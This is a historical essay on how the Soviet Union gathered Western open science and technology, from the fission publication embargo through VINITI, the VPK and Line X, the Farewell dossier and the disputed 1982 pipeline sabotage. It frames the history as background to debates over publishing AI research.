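# How closed states collect the open science and trade of democracies, and what it means for publishing AI research

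## How published knowledge becomes a rival's capability

Governments have long wanted to know what foreign scientists and engineers know, and much of it is in print. Researchers in the United States, Britain or France publish in journals, file patents, speak at conferences and show equipment at trade fairs, and almost anyone can read their work, attend the events or buy the equipment. Some states that tightly control their own publications and borders, above all the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China, have built permanent organisations to collect this material and pass it to their laboratories and arms makers. These states have also used purchases, exchanges of scholars and espionage. Some people now argue that the leading American AI laboratories should publish less because Chinese competitors read what they publish.

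It is easier to show that a rival reads published research than to show what the rival gains from it. A state can hold every issue of a journal and be no closer to the weapon that the journal's contributors went on to build. The atomic bomb is the earliest well-documented case. Physicists in several countries argued over whether to publish their work, and American physicists then stopped. Historians with access to Soviet archives have since worked out what information the Soviet Union had and when.

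### Degrees of openness

The rules on technical information depend on who holds it and what a government has decided about it. Open sources are those anyone may lawfully obtain, such as journals, patents, conference papers, government reports, trade-show literature and public code. Proprietary information belongs to a firm, which protects it through contracts and trade-secret law. Citizens may freely share export-controlled information at home, but the law limits sending it abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals. Only people with clearance may see classified information, which a government has judged too damaging to disclose. These categories are not always clear-cut. A patent normally gives its owner control over an invention in return for publishing it, but in the 1930s the British government agreed to an inventor's request to keep a nuclear patent secret.

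Openness is also a matter of degree. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published their theory of the nuclear chain reaction in a Soviet journal in 1939 and 1940, when British and French physicists had already stopped publishing on the subject. The Soviet Union became much more secretive after the war. Bukharin and Ananiev describe how the Politburo and the Council of Ministers tightened control over every field of science, stopped several foreign-language journals and imposed severe secrecy even on museums. Bukharin and Karpyuk, in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, found hidden opposition among Soviet scientists. The United States, meanwhile, kept much of its nuclear research secret.

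Reading a published paper is lawful, and authors publish so that others will read and use their work. Americans objected that the Soviet state directed this reading, did it on a large scale, and gave foreigners poor access in return. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to sift and route unclassified material from around the world. The National Academies also quote Frank Carlucci, then deputy secretary of defense, who complained that exchanges of scientists had mostly not been reciprocal. This does not make the reading improper, but it does mean that the two sides were not sharing their science equally.

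### Four steps and four types of knowledge

The 1982 study came from a panel under the physicist Dale Corson, which assessed how much open science was harming American security. Intelligence agencies gave its members secret briefings. The panel broke the transfer of technology into four steps: a rival tries to obtain information; the information reaches the rival's country; the rival absorbs it into its own technology; and the rival's armed forces grow stronger as a result. Absorption means turning an acquisition into a working product or weapon, and many acquisitions never get that far. The panel thought the Soviet system might absorb technology poorly, because weapon designers had weak incentives to innovate, the collecting effort was too large to deliver everything to the people who had asked for it, and secrecy cut Soviet scientists off from one another.

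Evidence thins out along this sequence. Investigators had seen many attempts and had documented some acquisitions, but they knew much less about absorption, and only fragments about military effect, which was what the panel most wanted to know. (On the evidence it had, the panel judged that scientific communication made up a very small part of the transfer.)

The National Academies panel also sorted what researchers know into four types: scientific theory; knowledge of who is working on what and how far they have got; information embodied in equipment; and know-how, the detailed skill that comes from watching and doing. Papers convey theory well because a competent reader can repeat the derivation. They also show who is working on what, since the first page gives names, institutions, dates and the choice of problem. To get the information embodied in equipment, a rival needs the equipment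 itself. Papers mostly leave out know-how. An author who reports the purity of a metal, for example, seldom records the spoiled batches or the adjustments that a technician makes by eye. The panel compared the way know-how spreads to an apprenticeship, in which a visitor takes part in ongoing research over a long period.

According to the National Academies panel, American controls relied on classifying documents and licensing exports of physical products. They were poorly suited to containing know-how, which can spread without either.

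### Szilard's campaign and the American embargo

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, was thinking about nuclear secrecy years before there were any results to keep secret. In the early 1930s he saw that if a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, and the process would multiply with enormous force. He took out the secret British patent. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that in 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were cool to the idea. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

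That changed in the winter of 1938–39, when scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden established that neutrons can split uranium. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission releases, which a good laboratory could measure. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, correctly guessing that Joliot's group was working on the question. He explained that physicists might decide to hold back publication, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot about uranium but did not mention secrecy. Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea had been "Nuts!" No cable had come by March, when the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

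Fermi and Szilard had the same result by then. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay printing. At the end of the month the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to the French. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

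Joliot's group refused in April. Smyth's official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes this to one letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who had Joliot's papers and the recollections of his collaborator Lew Kowarski, found several reasons. The French believed in open science, and they could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and an American news release had misled them into thinking that a group in Washington had beaten them to the discovery. Finally, they expected privately circulated copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

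On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5). The paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and Weart thinks it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

Physicists did set up their own embargo a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld work on fission, but American journals went on publishing it much as before, and the US government's uranium committee left the matter to the scientists. Szilard held back one of his own papers in February 1940 and persuaded others to do the same. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors, asking them to send his group papers on fission before printing them. The group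 let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, which Breit told editors he expected to publish eventually under their original dates. Within weeks the system covered the whole country. It started just too late to stop a letter from Berkeley, in the *Physical Review* of 15 June, on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium.

Weart thinks that publishing one measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. The reactor Fermi had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and he and Herbert Anderson had measured carbon and found that it absorbs very few. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. German physicists later made their own measurements, got too high a value, and gave up on carbon in favor of heavy hydrogen, of which they never had enough.

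That is a guess about what German physicists would have done with a better number, and the German project had other troubles. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the scientific community was divided and that a leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, may never have made a real effort to work out what a bomb required. Even so, the carbon figure is the best evidence in the fission story that withholding can work. The withheld knowledge was a single value that a paper would have conveyed in full and that any competent reader could have used at once.

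### What Soviet physicists took from the journals

Soviet physicists learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939, according to *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute that trained most of the later bomb scientists. Zeldovich and Khariton were soon calculating the conditions for a chain reaction. They drew heavily on a paper by Rudolf Peierls about critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain such a reaction. Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published it in a Cambridge journal after wondering whether he should.

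Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch then built on the same paper in a secret 1940 memorandum that showed the British government a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. The MAUD committee, which the British set up to test the memorandum, put the figure at 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) in a secret report of July 1941. Zeldovich and Khariton, both good theorists, came very close to that figure by working from the published paper. They arrived at 10 kilograms, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

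It did them little good at the time, because the German invasion of June 1941 stopped the work. The article with the estimate, which they had sent to a Soviet journal that year, was not published until 1983. Officials had not acted on earlier advice either. In February 1941 Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged military work on uranium in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), based on recent research papers, "most of them published abroad". Two months later the Radium Institute (1941) of the Academy of Sciences reviewed proposals from Maslov and his colleagues for a uranium explosive and for centrifuges, and judged that practical use of fission was "a more or less distant prospect". In the Corson panel's terms, the Soviet Union had acquired the physics but had not yet absorbed it.

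### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and another young Soviet physicist discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and they reported it in the *Physical Review*. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, remarks that the paper then became publicly invisible, though it was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists.

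By 1942 Flyorov was an air force lieutenant and was trying without success to persuade his colleagues to resume nuclear research. He found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own programme. Peierls told this story in a 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, and added that Flyorov's conclusion was right.

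Breit's embargo kept the theory secret but revealed that research was under way. When a censor stops a whole field from publishing, outsiders can see that the papers have stopped, and the busier the field was, the easier this is to notice. Breit's group had approved some innocuous papers for publication, but Flyorov still noticed that the others were missing.

It is less certain how much the letter changed. Popular Russian accounts treat it as decisive. Dyakov and Gurevich are more careful, writing that the fate of the originals of Flyorov's letters is unclear, though one reached Sergei Kaftanov, the wartime government's commissioner for science. Peierls doubted that the letter would have been enough without other news, because Soviet intelligence had the MAUD report. A copy had reached Moscow by October 1941, half a year before Flyorov wrote. Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*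 links the renewal of research to intelligence about work in Germany, Britain and the United States. An archive's introduction to a later letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the project, credits both the scientists and the spies.

Flyorov learned from the silence in the journals, but Stalin probably learned little from it that was not already in a file in Moscow. Flyorov's inference may still have mattered, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the file, and nobody could have planted an absence of papers in the public journals. It is unclear whether anyone compared the inference with the agents' reports. Stalin signed the order to investigate a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942.

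### The stolen design and the Smyth Report

Igor Kurchatov first saw the intelligence that autumn and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Spies went on supplying him, and a reviewer in Physics Today writes that this gave him a clear grasp of American progress. The best material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Fuchs reported that plutonium splits spontaneously at a high rate, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. The high rate meant that a plutonium bomb had to work by implosion, with explosives squeezing the core from all sides. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the bomb itself, which no journal could have provided. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov, under pressure to be quick, decided to copy the American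 design.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released Henry Smyth's history of the Manhattan Project, written for its director, General Leslie Groves. The Smyth Report gave the general picture and left out the details. Critics objected at the time that the general picture was enough to guide anyone who tried to follow it, and that they would work out the details as they went.

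Soviet translators quickly produced a faithful Russian edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish went through it in 1948 and noticed that they had compared the army's first printing of about a thousand copies with the later one from Princeton University Press. This was Flyorov's method on a smaller scale, since a difference between two official texts points to something that somebody thought worth changing.

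Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet scientists had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, and that both secret and public information, including the Smyth Report, helped them choose among the possible methods. He did not say how much each contributed. The Smyth Report did have two uses that stolen papers lacked. Khariton's team could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable and had to check everything, and the official American account gave them some independent confirmation of at least the outline. The report could also go to everyone on the project, whereas Kurchatov had to conceal where his intelligence came from. He shared some of it with Khariton but kept much of it from his other subordinates, who attributed his insights to remarkable scientific intuition.

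Much of the work owed little to either source. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. The bombing of Hiroshima prompted an expansion, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them digging for uranium, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Some know-how came with people such as Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project and helped set up the same process in the Soviet Union. The engineers still had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. They tested the bomb on 29 August 1949, about two years after Kurchatov's original target.

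Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Their 1953 thermonuclear test supports this view, since Peierls reports that intelligence did not help them design the device.

Anyone who proposes to withhold research faces two questions that the fission case raised early. The first is whether a rival will learn something from the silence itself. Flyorov did, though the embargo may still have been worthwhile because it kept the carbon figure secret. The second is how much publication adds to what a rival can steal. The National Academies panel pointed out that a definitive answer would require analysts to trace information from its origin, through some channel, into a particular weapon, in enough cases to generalise. Even with Kurchatov's own reports on the intelligence and long conversations with Khariton, historians of the Soviet bomb find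 it hard to say how many months the Smyth Report saved.

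## The Soviet collection system and what the Farewell dossier revealed, 1952–1985

In 1952 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up an institute to read the world's scientific literature and summarise it in Russian. The government reorganised it in 1955 as the All-Union Institute for Scientific and Technical Information, known as VINITI, and added applied science to its work, according to the Library of Congress guide *Russian Abstract Journals in Science and Technology*. Its director, A. I. Mikhailov, reported in *On the Functioning of the All-Union Institute for Scientific and Technical Information* that VINITI received 12,250 foreign periodicals in 1957. Its material came from 88 countries in 50 languages, partly by subscription and partly through exchanges with 580 organisations, some of them American and British.

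Clerks at VINITI registered each publication and passed it to a group that read its language. The group marked each article for one or more subject offices, while a separate group took all the patents. The staff cut up one copy of a journal if they had two, and photographed the pages if they had only one. Editors then sent the article to an outside specialist, who wrote an abstract of up to a page. The abstract had to give the method and results, with measurements in metric units and actual numbers instead of generalities. VINITI printed 455,000 entries in 1957, about 1,250 a day, four to six months after the originals arrived. Readers could order whole articles, and the institute sent out some 400,000 photocopies that year.

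None of this was secret. About 30 countries subscribed to the abstracts, and Eugene Garfield, who founded the American Institute for Scientific Information, recalls in *The ISI-VINITI Connection* that VINITI partly inspired the institute's name. VINITI employed tens of thousands of people at its height, according to *Soviet scientific publishing and the prehistory of preprints* (Hammarfelt and Dahlin, 2024). A good part of what American officials later counted as Soviet collection was therefore a library service that did the same job as its Western counterparts on a larger scale.

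The State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) arranged the agreements under which Soviet scientists visited Western countries, and it controlled the scarce foreign currency that Soviet organisations needed to buy technology legally. When the GKNT could not get something openly, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly, according to the CIA's secret paper *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (23 February 1982). The Academy of Sciences sent people abroad on exchanges and to conferences. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said intelligence officers told these travellers what to look for and expected them to assess Western colleagues as possible recruits, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984).

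Soviet collectors got some of their most useful reading from the US government. The Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service (NTIS) distributed reports by federal agencies and their contractors, and Soviet buyers sought its documents on the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. The CIA reported that the Soviets had recently bought tens of thousands of unclassified American documents on subjects such as guided missiles, space vehicles and weapons standards. Some of the documents they obtained had been secret until the government automatically released them after a fixed period.

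The full Corson panel put the number of people doing this sifting in the tens of thousands. The six panel members with the highest clearances put it at perhaps 100,000 in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982). They did not explain that number, and elsewhere in the memorandum they also wrote of "tens of thousands". They had seen no meaningful intelligence on whether the material reached weapon designers.

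Deutch and colleagues also wrote that the Soviets first gathered whatever they could from open sources, then sought the rest through illegal purchases or espionage.

### How a designer's request became a requirement

The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, decided much of what the collectors targeted. Its members were the ministers in charge of aviation, electronics, shipbuilding, missiles and other arms industries, and it coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives the fullest public account of what the VPK wanted collected. The US government published this white paper to persuade allies and companies to guard their technology better.

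The cycle began in a design bureau. Before the authorities approved a major project, they compared it with the best Western equivalent, and designers had to repeat the comparison as the work went on, so a designer who was behind knew what to ask for. Bureaus in twelve industries sent in requests, and the VPK turned those it approved into requirements. Each requirement named a document or a piece of hardware, the ministry that wanted it, the agencies assigned to collect it and often a maximum price. Some also named the firm that had the item, or even a person who worked there.

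In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documentation on several models of the IBM 370, then a leading American mainframe. It asked for operating-system data no older than 1974 and for information about IBM's new projects. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source. Soviet engineers based their Ryad computers on the 370, so they needed manuals that matched the machines they were copying.

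In the early 1980s, the Ministry of the Electronics Industry requested samples and documentation of a memory-chip tester made by the American firm Fairchild. It wanted to copy the tester and to buy more of them for its production lines. The VPK assigned this requirement to both the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The Soviets got the tester and copied its design, which they estimated saved several hundred man-years of work. Such a tester could also help them copy Western chips.

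The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, a sum that the Office of the Secretary of Defense put at roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. The VPK allowed more than 50,000 rubles for papers on the control system of the American space shuttle, more than 200,000 for selected research on missile defence, and more than 1.25 million for a Mark 46 torpedo.

### Collectors and the yearly report

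The KGB created a department for this work, Directorate T, in 1970. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in units called Line X. Most had scientific training, and they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, the intelligence service of the Soviet general staff, had no separate scientific corps but expected all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect technology. It fulfilled far more requirements than the KGB for several arms industries, including ten times as many for communications equipment. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed this to bolder methods, better cover jobs and a clearer understanding of what the designers wanted.

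East European services took on many of the same requirements, often in return for economic concessions to their governments. They had some advantages in the West, where people saw them as less threatening than the Soviets and some governments restricted their travel less. The CIA's 1982 public white paper, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes the case of William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence firm. Bell was short of money and became friendly with a neighbour, a Polish intelligence officer who was vice president of a Polish-owned machinery company in the United States. Over three years Bell sold him more than 20 secret reports for about $110,000.

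The VPK often gave one requirement to several agencies. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet and East European intelligence services helped to fulfil 60 to 70 per cent of the requirements that the VPK counted as fully met. The Academy of Sciences, the GKNT and a committee for foreign economic relations together had a hand in about 20 per cent, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade in about 15. (Spies had a much larger share in the acquisitions that the Soviets themselves rated most important.)

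Collectors delivered their material to a Technical Center, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described as a clearing house for requirements, acquisitions and reports. The ministries had to report how they were using the material. The VPK used their evaluations to compile a yearly report with the number of documents and samples, the requirements met, and the rubles saved. The report went to the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies to the collectors. In a typical year the collectors wholly or partly met about a third of the requirements, and the list of requirements grew by about 15 per cent.

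American analysts later relied heavily on these Soviet estimates of savings. The estimates came from the ministries that had asked for the items, and the collectors had reason to welcome a high figure. The Office of the Secretary of Defense conceded that Soviet managers generally inflated savings, but it considered the totals conservative because they mostly counted labour and left out capital costs.

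### Conferences, trade shows and factory visits

Much of the collecting happened in places open to any visitor. The VPK picked out in advance at least 35 scientific conferences around the world, on subjects such as radar, lasers, materials and microelectronics, that were likely to help with particular military research problems. The GRU covered the International Radar Conference, from which Soviet engineers took improved circuit designs for satellite and aircraft radars. The KGB covered a conference on integrated optics, which the Soviets credited with helping them find a new type of device for fibre-optic communications. An engineer who already knew which part of a radar was giving trouble could learn more at such a meeting than one with only a general interest in radar.

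Commercial and government services had begun to index technical reports electronically, so Soviet engineers could find the ones they wanted without searching printed abstracts. NASA's reports and contractor studies were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. They covered the space shuttle's airframe design, materials, flight computers and propulsion.

The VPK also targeted universities, and the number of American campuses named in its instructions rose from about 20 in the late 1970s to more than 60 in the early 1980s. It mostly wanted applied engineering from them, such as work on titanium alloys and aerodynamics, rather than basic research. American analysts found that the backgrounds of the Soviet and East European scientists who visited a university roughly matched the needs the VPK had listed for it. But they had little evidence that particular visitors were acting on instructions,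 and Soviet scientists would have wanted to visit the leading laboratories in their fields anyway.

At trade shows, Soviet visitors could see equipment before anyone had restricted it. According to the CIA, they attended regularly and then tried to visit small and medium-sized firms that were developing new technology. These firms were attractive because their products might have military uses the US government had not yet noticed. Under détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, the two governments also set up joint technical commissions, which brought Soviet delegations into American factories from 1972.

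Gus Weiss, who worked on technology exports for the National Security Council, was one of the few officials who worried about Soviet delegations at the time. In *Duping the Soviets* (1996), he writes that about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Except for the taking of metal samples, nearly everything Weiss describes here was legal.

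A slower method was to post Soviet quality inspectors, called acceptance engineers, to Western factories making goods for Soviet customers. They usually stayed for a year or more. Some were intelligence officers, and others agreed to collect for the intelligence services. The inspectors could watch skilled people at work every day, which is how the Corson panel thought know-how usually spread.

### The trade diversion programme

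The Office of the Secretary of Defense distinguished the VPK's programme from a second one, for trade diversion, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade ran with the intelligence services. The VPK usually wanted one example of a machine to study or copy, while the trade diversion programme was meant to obtain enough machines to run a factory. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, along with 99 diffusion furnaces and ten machines for aligning circuit patterns. Over about a decade, the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some of them legally.

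The Soviet Union obtained many embargoed goods through Western traders, who bought them on false papers and shipped them through several countries. A trader typically agreed on a contract in Moscow, set up the front companies, arranged the shipping and collected payment through a bank. Soviet officials in the West stayed away from these deals, so counter-intelligence officers had little to find. The best-known trader was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms. In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union several American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through South Africa and West Germany. West German and Swedish customs officers stopped part of the shipment, but a Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had caught only seven of fifteen containers.

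The two programmes sometimes sought the same products and shared some officers. But the difference between them matters a great deal when deciding whether to restrict scientific papers. The Soviets could not have got 99 furnaces from published papers, and customs officers were better placed than journal editors to stop the shipments.

### Vetrov's documents

Until 1981 American officials knew about some of these episodes but not the system behind them. Weiss and a few colleagues suspected a master plan and asked the people in charge of intelligence priorities for help. They replied that there was no evidence, that the Soviets did not usually work this way, and that nobody had asked for the information. President Carter later took an interest in the loss of computers to Soviet arms makers, and the CIA assigned staff to the subject, but American officials still had no information from inside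 the system.

The Farewell dossier came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer who evaluated what Line X sent home to Directorate T. The KGB had posted him to Paris in 1965. In 1970 he crashed his car while drunk and called Jacques Prévost, a French electronics executive, who helped him hide the accident. Prévost also had ties to the DST, France's domestic counter-intelligence service. According to Peter Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024), Vetrov contacted Prévost again in 1980 and offered to spy. From the spring of 1981 he passed documents to the wife of a French military attaché by swapping shopping baskets with her in a Moscow market. He did not ask for money or a new life in the West. Weiss calls his motives ideological, while Oleson mentions frustration with Soviet life and perhaps a grudge about promotion.

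The DST called Vetrov Farewell. In July 1981 President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him at the Ottawa summit, and the French then gave the material to the CIA. The Farewell dossier contained about 4,000 documents according to Weiss, or 4,000 pages according to Oleson. It listed the Soviet organisations that collected technology and included summary reports on what Directorate T wanted, had obtained and still lacked. Vetrov also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten posts abroad and provided more than 100 leads to help identify people they had recruited.

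Weiss thought the dossier confirmed the master plan and showed that the Soviets had collected more than he had feared. Since 1970, Line X had obtained thousands of documents and samples relating to computers, radar, machine tools and semiconductors. He writes that it had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later estimated that about a third of the requirements on the whole VPK list were met each year. The two figures may be compatible, since a requirement could stay on the list for several years and Weiss counted only Line X, but the higher figure does not measure the success rate of the whole system.

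The list of what the Soviets had failed to get was valuable too, because it showed where their industry was weak. A French official who studied the papers thought it absurd that the West was paying for both its own military budget and its adversary's. The official found it even "more absurd" that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*.

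Vetrov spied for less than a year. In February 1982 he stabbed a KGB colleague to death in Moscow and wounded the woman he was having an affair with. A court sent him to prison for the killing. The KGB discovered his spying after he wrote a careless letter to his wife, and he was executed in early 1983.

### Where the white papers got their information

The CIA's secret paper of February 1982, issued a few months after the dossier reached Washington, states that the VPK directed the whole effort. The public version released in April is nearly the same in many places, but the corresponding passage omits the VPK and refers only to approval at the highest levels of party and government. The CIA may have removed the name to protect a source inside the Soviet system. But Deutch and colleagues named the VPK in their unclassified memorandum later the same year, so the name cannot have been very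 closely guarded. The CIA also had other informants. The public version attributes details of how the Soviets directed their allies' collecting to a former East European intelligence officer who had talked in the late 1970s.

The first publication that can be traced to Vetrov with some confidence is an article on how the Soviet Union organised its technological espionage, which the French journal *Défense Nationale* published in December 1983. NZPA's *Farewell's tips unmasked Soviet agent* reported in January 1986 that, according to the journalist Thierry Wolton, who had help from French intelligence officials, Farewell's senior handler had written the article from the 4,000 documents.

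The American white paper of 1985 resembles Weiss's description of the dossier much more closely than the 1982 paper does. It includes the list of collecting organisations, the goals, the achievements and the unmet requirements that Weiss describes, often with Soviet figures for the late 1970s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said only that the United States and allied countries had obtained the information "directly". The paper also names several Western agents whom the Soviets had lost, among them the French engineer Pierre Bourdiol and the West German aircraft planner Manfred Rotsch. Oleson credits Vetrov with exposing both, but their cases were public by then, so the paper could have named them without drawing on the dossier.

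Vetrov cannot have supplied everything in the 1985 paper. It gives staff numbers for a trade ministry department in 1983, when he was dead, and discusses requirements met well into the five-year plan for 1981 to 1985. It also has a good deal on the GRU, for which he did not work. Air & Space Forces Magazine had already printed some of its main totals, 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, in December 1984. Vetrov was probably an important source for the Soviet statistics up to 1981, but neither American paper names him, and the link is an inference from the dates and the contents. That inference is much weaker for the public part of the 1982 paper.

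### The expulsions

France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. Until then, Paris had been one of the largest Line X posts. That year, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets, many of whom had jobs connected with the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The CIA had sent its deputy director to brief NATO governments on Line X. By Weiss's count, Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 intelligence officers and their sources.

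Oleson gives higher numbers. He reports that countries other than France expelled another 150 Line X officers over the following year, and that the KGB brought home 200 more officers before anyone could arrest or expel them. That makes 350, more than the nearly 300 Line X officers American analysts believed the KGB had abroad, so presumably the 200 included officers from other branches, or one of the two figures is too high.

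Weiss thought that Line X operations in Europe collapsed and that Soviet technology collection never recovered. The second claim is harder to accept because some GRU officers escaped exposure, and the GRU had been a very productive collector for the arms industries. The East European services and the traders who shipped embargoed equipment were also still at work. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense was still warning about a large and growing effort, although most of its statistics came from before the expulsions and it had its own reasons to sound alarmed. The expulsions also did not stop VINITI from receiving its journals or the GKNT from buying reports.

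### Flawed goods for Line X

Weiss had proposed a different response in January 1982. As he tells it, he suggested to CIA director William Casey that they use the list of unmet requirements to supply Line X with what it wanted. American intelligence would first alter the products so that they seemed genuine on arrival but failed later. Weiss argued that the operation would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would begin to distrust everything Line X had collected. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

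The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the deception programme with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Defense Department also supplied misleading information on stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence. Weiss cites an earlier report in *Aviation Week and Space Technology* as evidence that the programme existed. He is the only source for most of the results, and the programme was his own idea.

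Some of Weiss's claims also fit poorly with other American accounts. He writes that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, but Casey called it "a virtual copy of ours", and the Office of the Secretary of Defense said that NASA's unclassified documents had helped the Soviets build it faster. Bad data may have gone into the project along with a great deal of good data, but Weiss does not show what effect the bad data had. He also maintains that the KGB never detected the deception programme. Oleson, relying on an online documentary, reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the Soviets that the Americans might be feeding them false shuttle data.

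### The disputed pipeline explosion

The operation's most famous result, a 1982 explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, may never have happened. Thomas Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, described it in his memoir *At the Abyss*, and newspapers repeated the story in 2004. In Reed's account, the Soviets needed software to control the new pipeline. An American supplier turned them down, so a KGB agent set out to steal the programs from a Canadian company. The CIA had learned of the plan from Vetrov's material and arranged for an altered version. The software ran normally for some months, then reset the pumps and valves to pressures that the welds could not withstand. Reed writes that American infrared satellites detected the enormous explosion, and that Weiss came down the hall to tell worried colleagues to ignore it.

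Reed worked in the White House at about that time and knew Weiss. If Weiss's account is at all reliable, the deception programme existed, and his article does say that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. Oleson treats the explosion as fact in the body of his article and says it cost the Soviet Union billions of dollars in export earnings.

Oleson's own notes contain the evidence against the claim that software sabotage caused a Soviet pipeline explosion in 1982. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports from that year confirming the explosion, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. He considers the evidence too thin to prove sabotage by software. A former KGB official has denied the story, and the US government has released no satellite data to support it. Weiss had good reason to mention such a success in 1996,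 but he wrote only about turbines and didn't mention software or an explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission, though he was free to describe the rest of the operation.

The dates are also a problem. Versions of the story put the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October 1982. Weiss met Casey in January, the first altered goods went out a few months later, and Reed says the software ran for four or five months before failing. This timeline rules out April and makes June very unlikely. An explosion in the autumn would fit, but nobody has produced a Soviet record, satellite image or newspaper report of one.

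## What open sources were worth to the Soviet Union and to the West

In its 1985 white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the VPK's collectors acquired about 100,000 documents a year and that about 90 per cent of these were unclassified. Western firms or governments restricted 10 to 20 per cent of the unclassified documents in some other way, for instance as proprietary data. That leaves 72,000 to 81,000 documents a year that anyone could lawfully have obtained.

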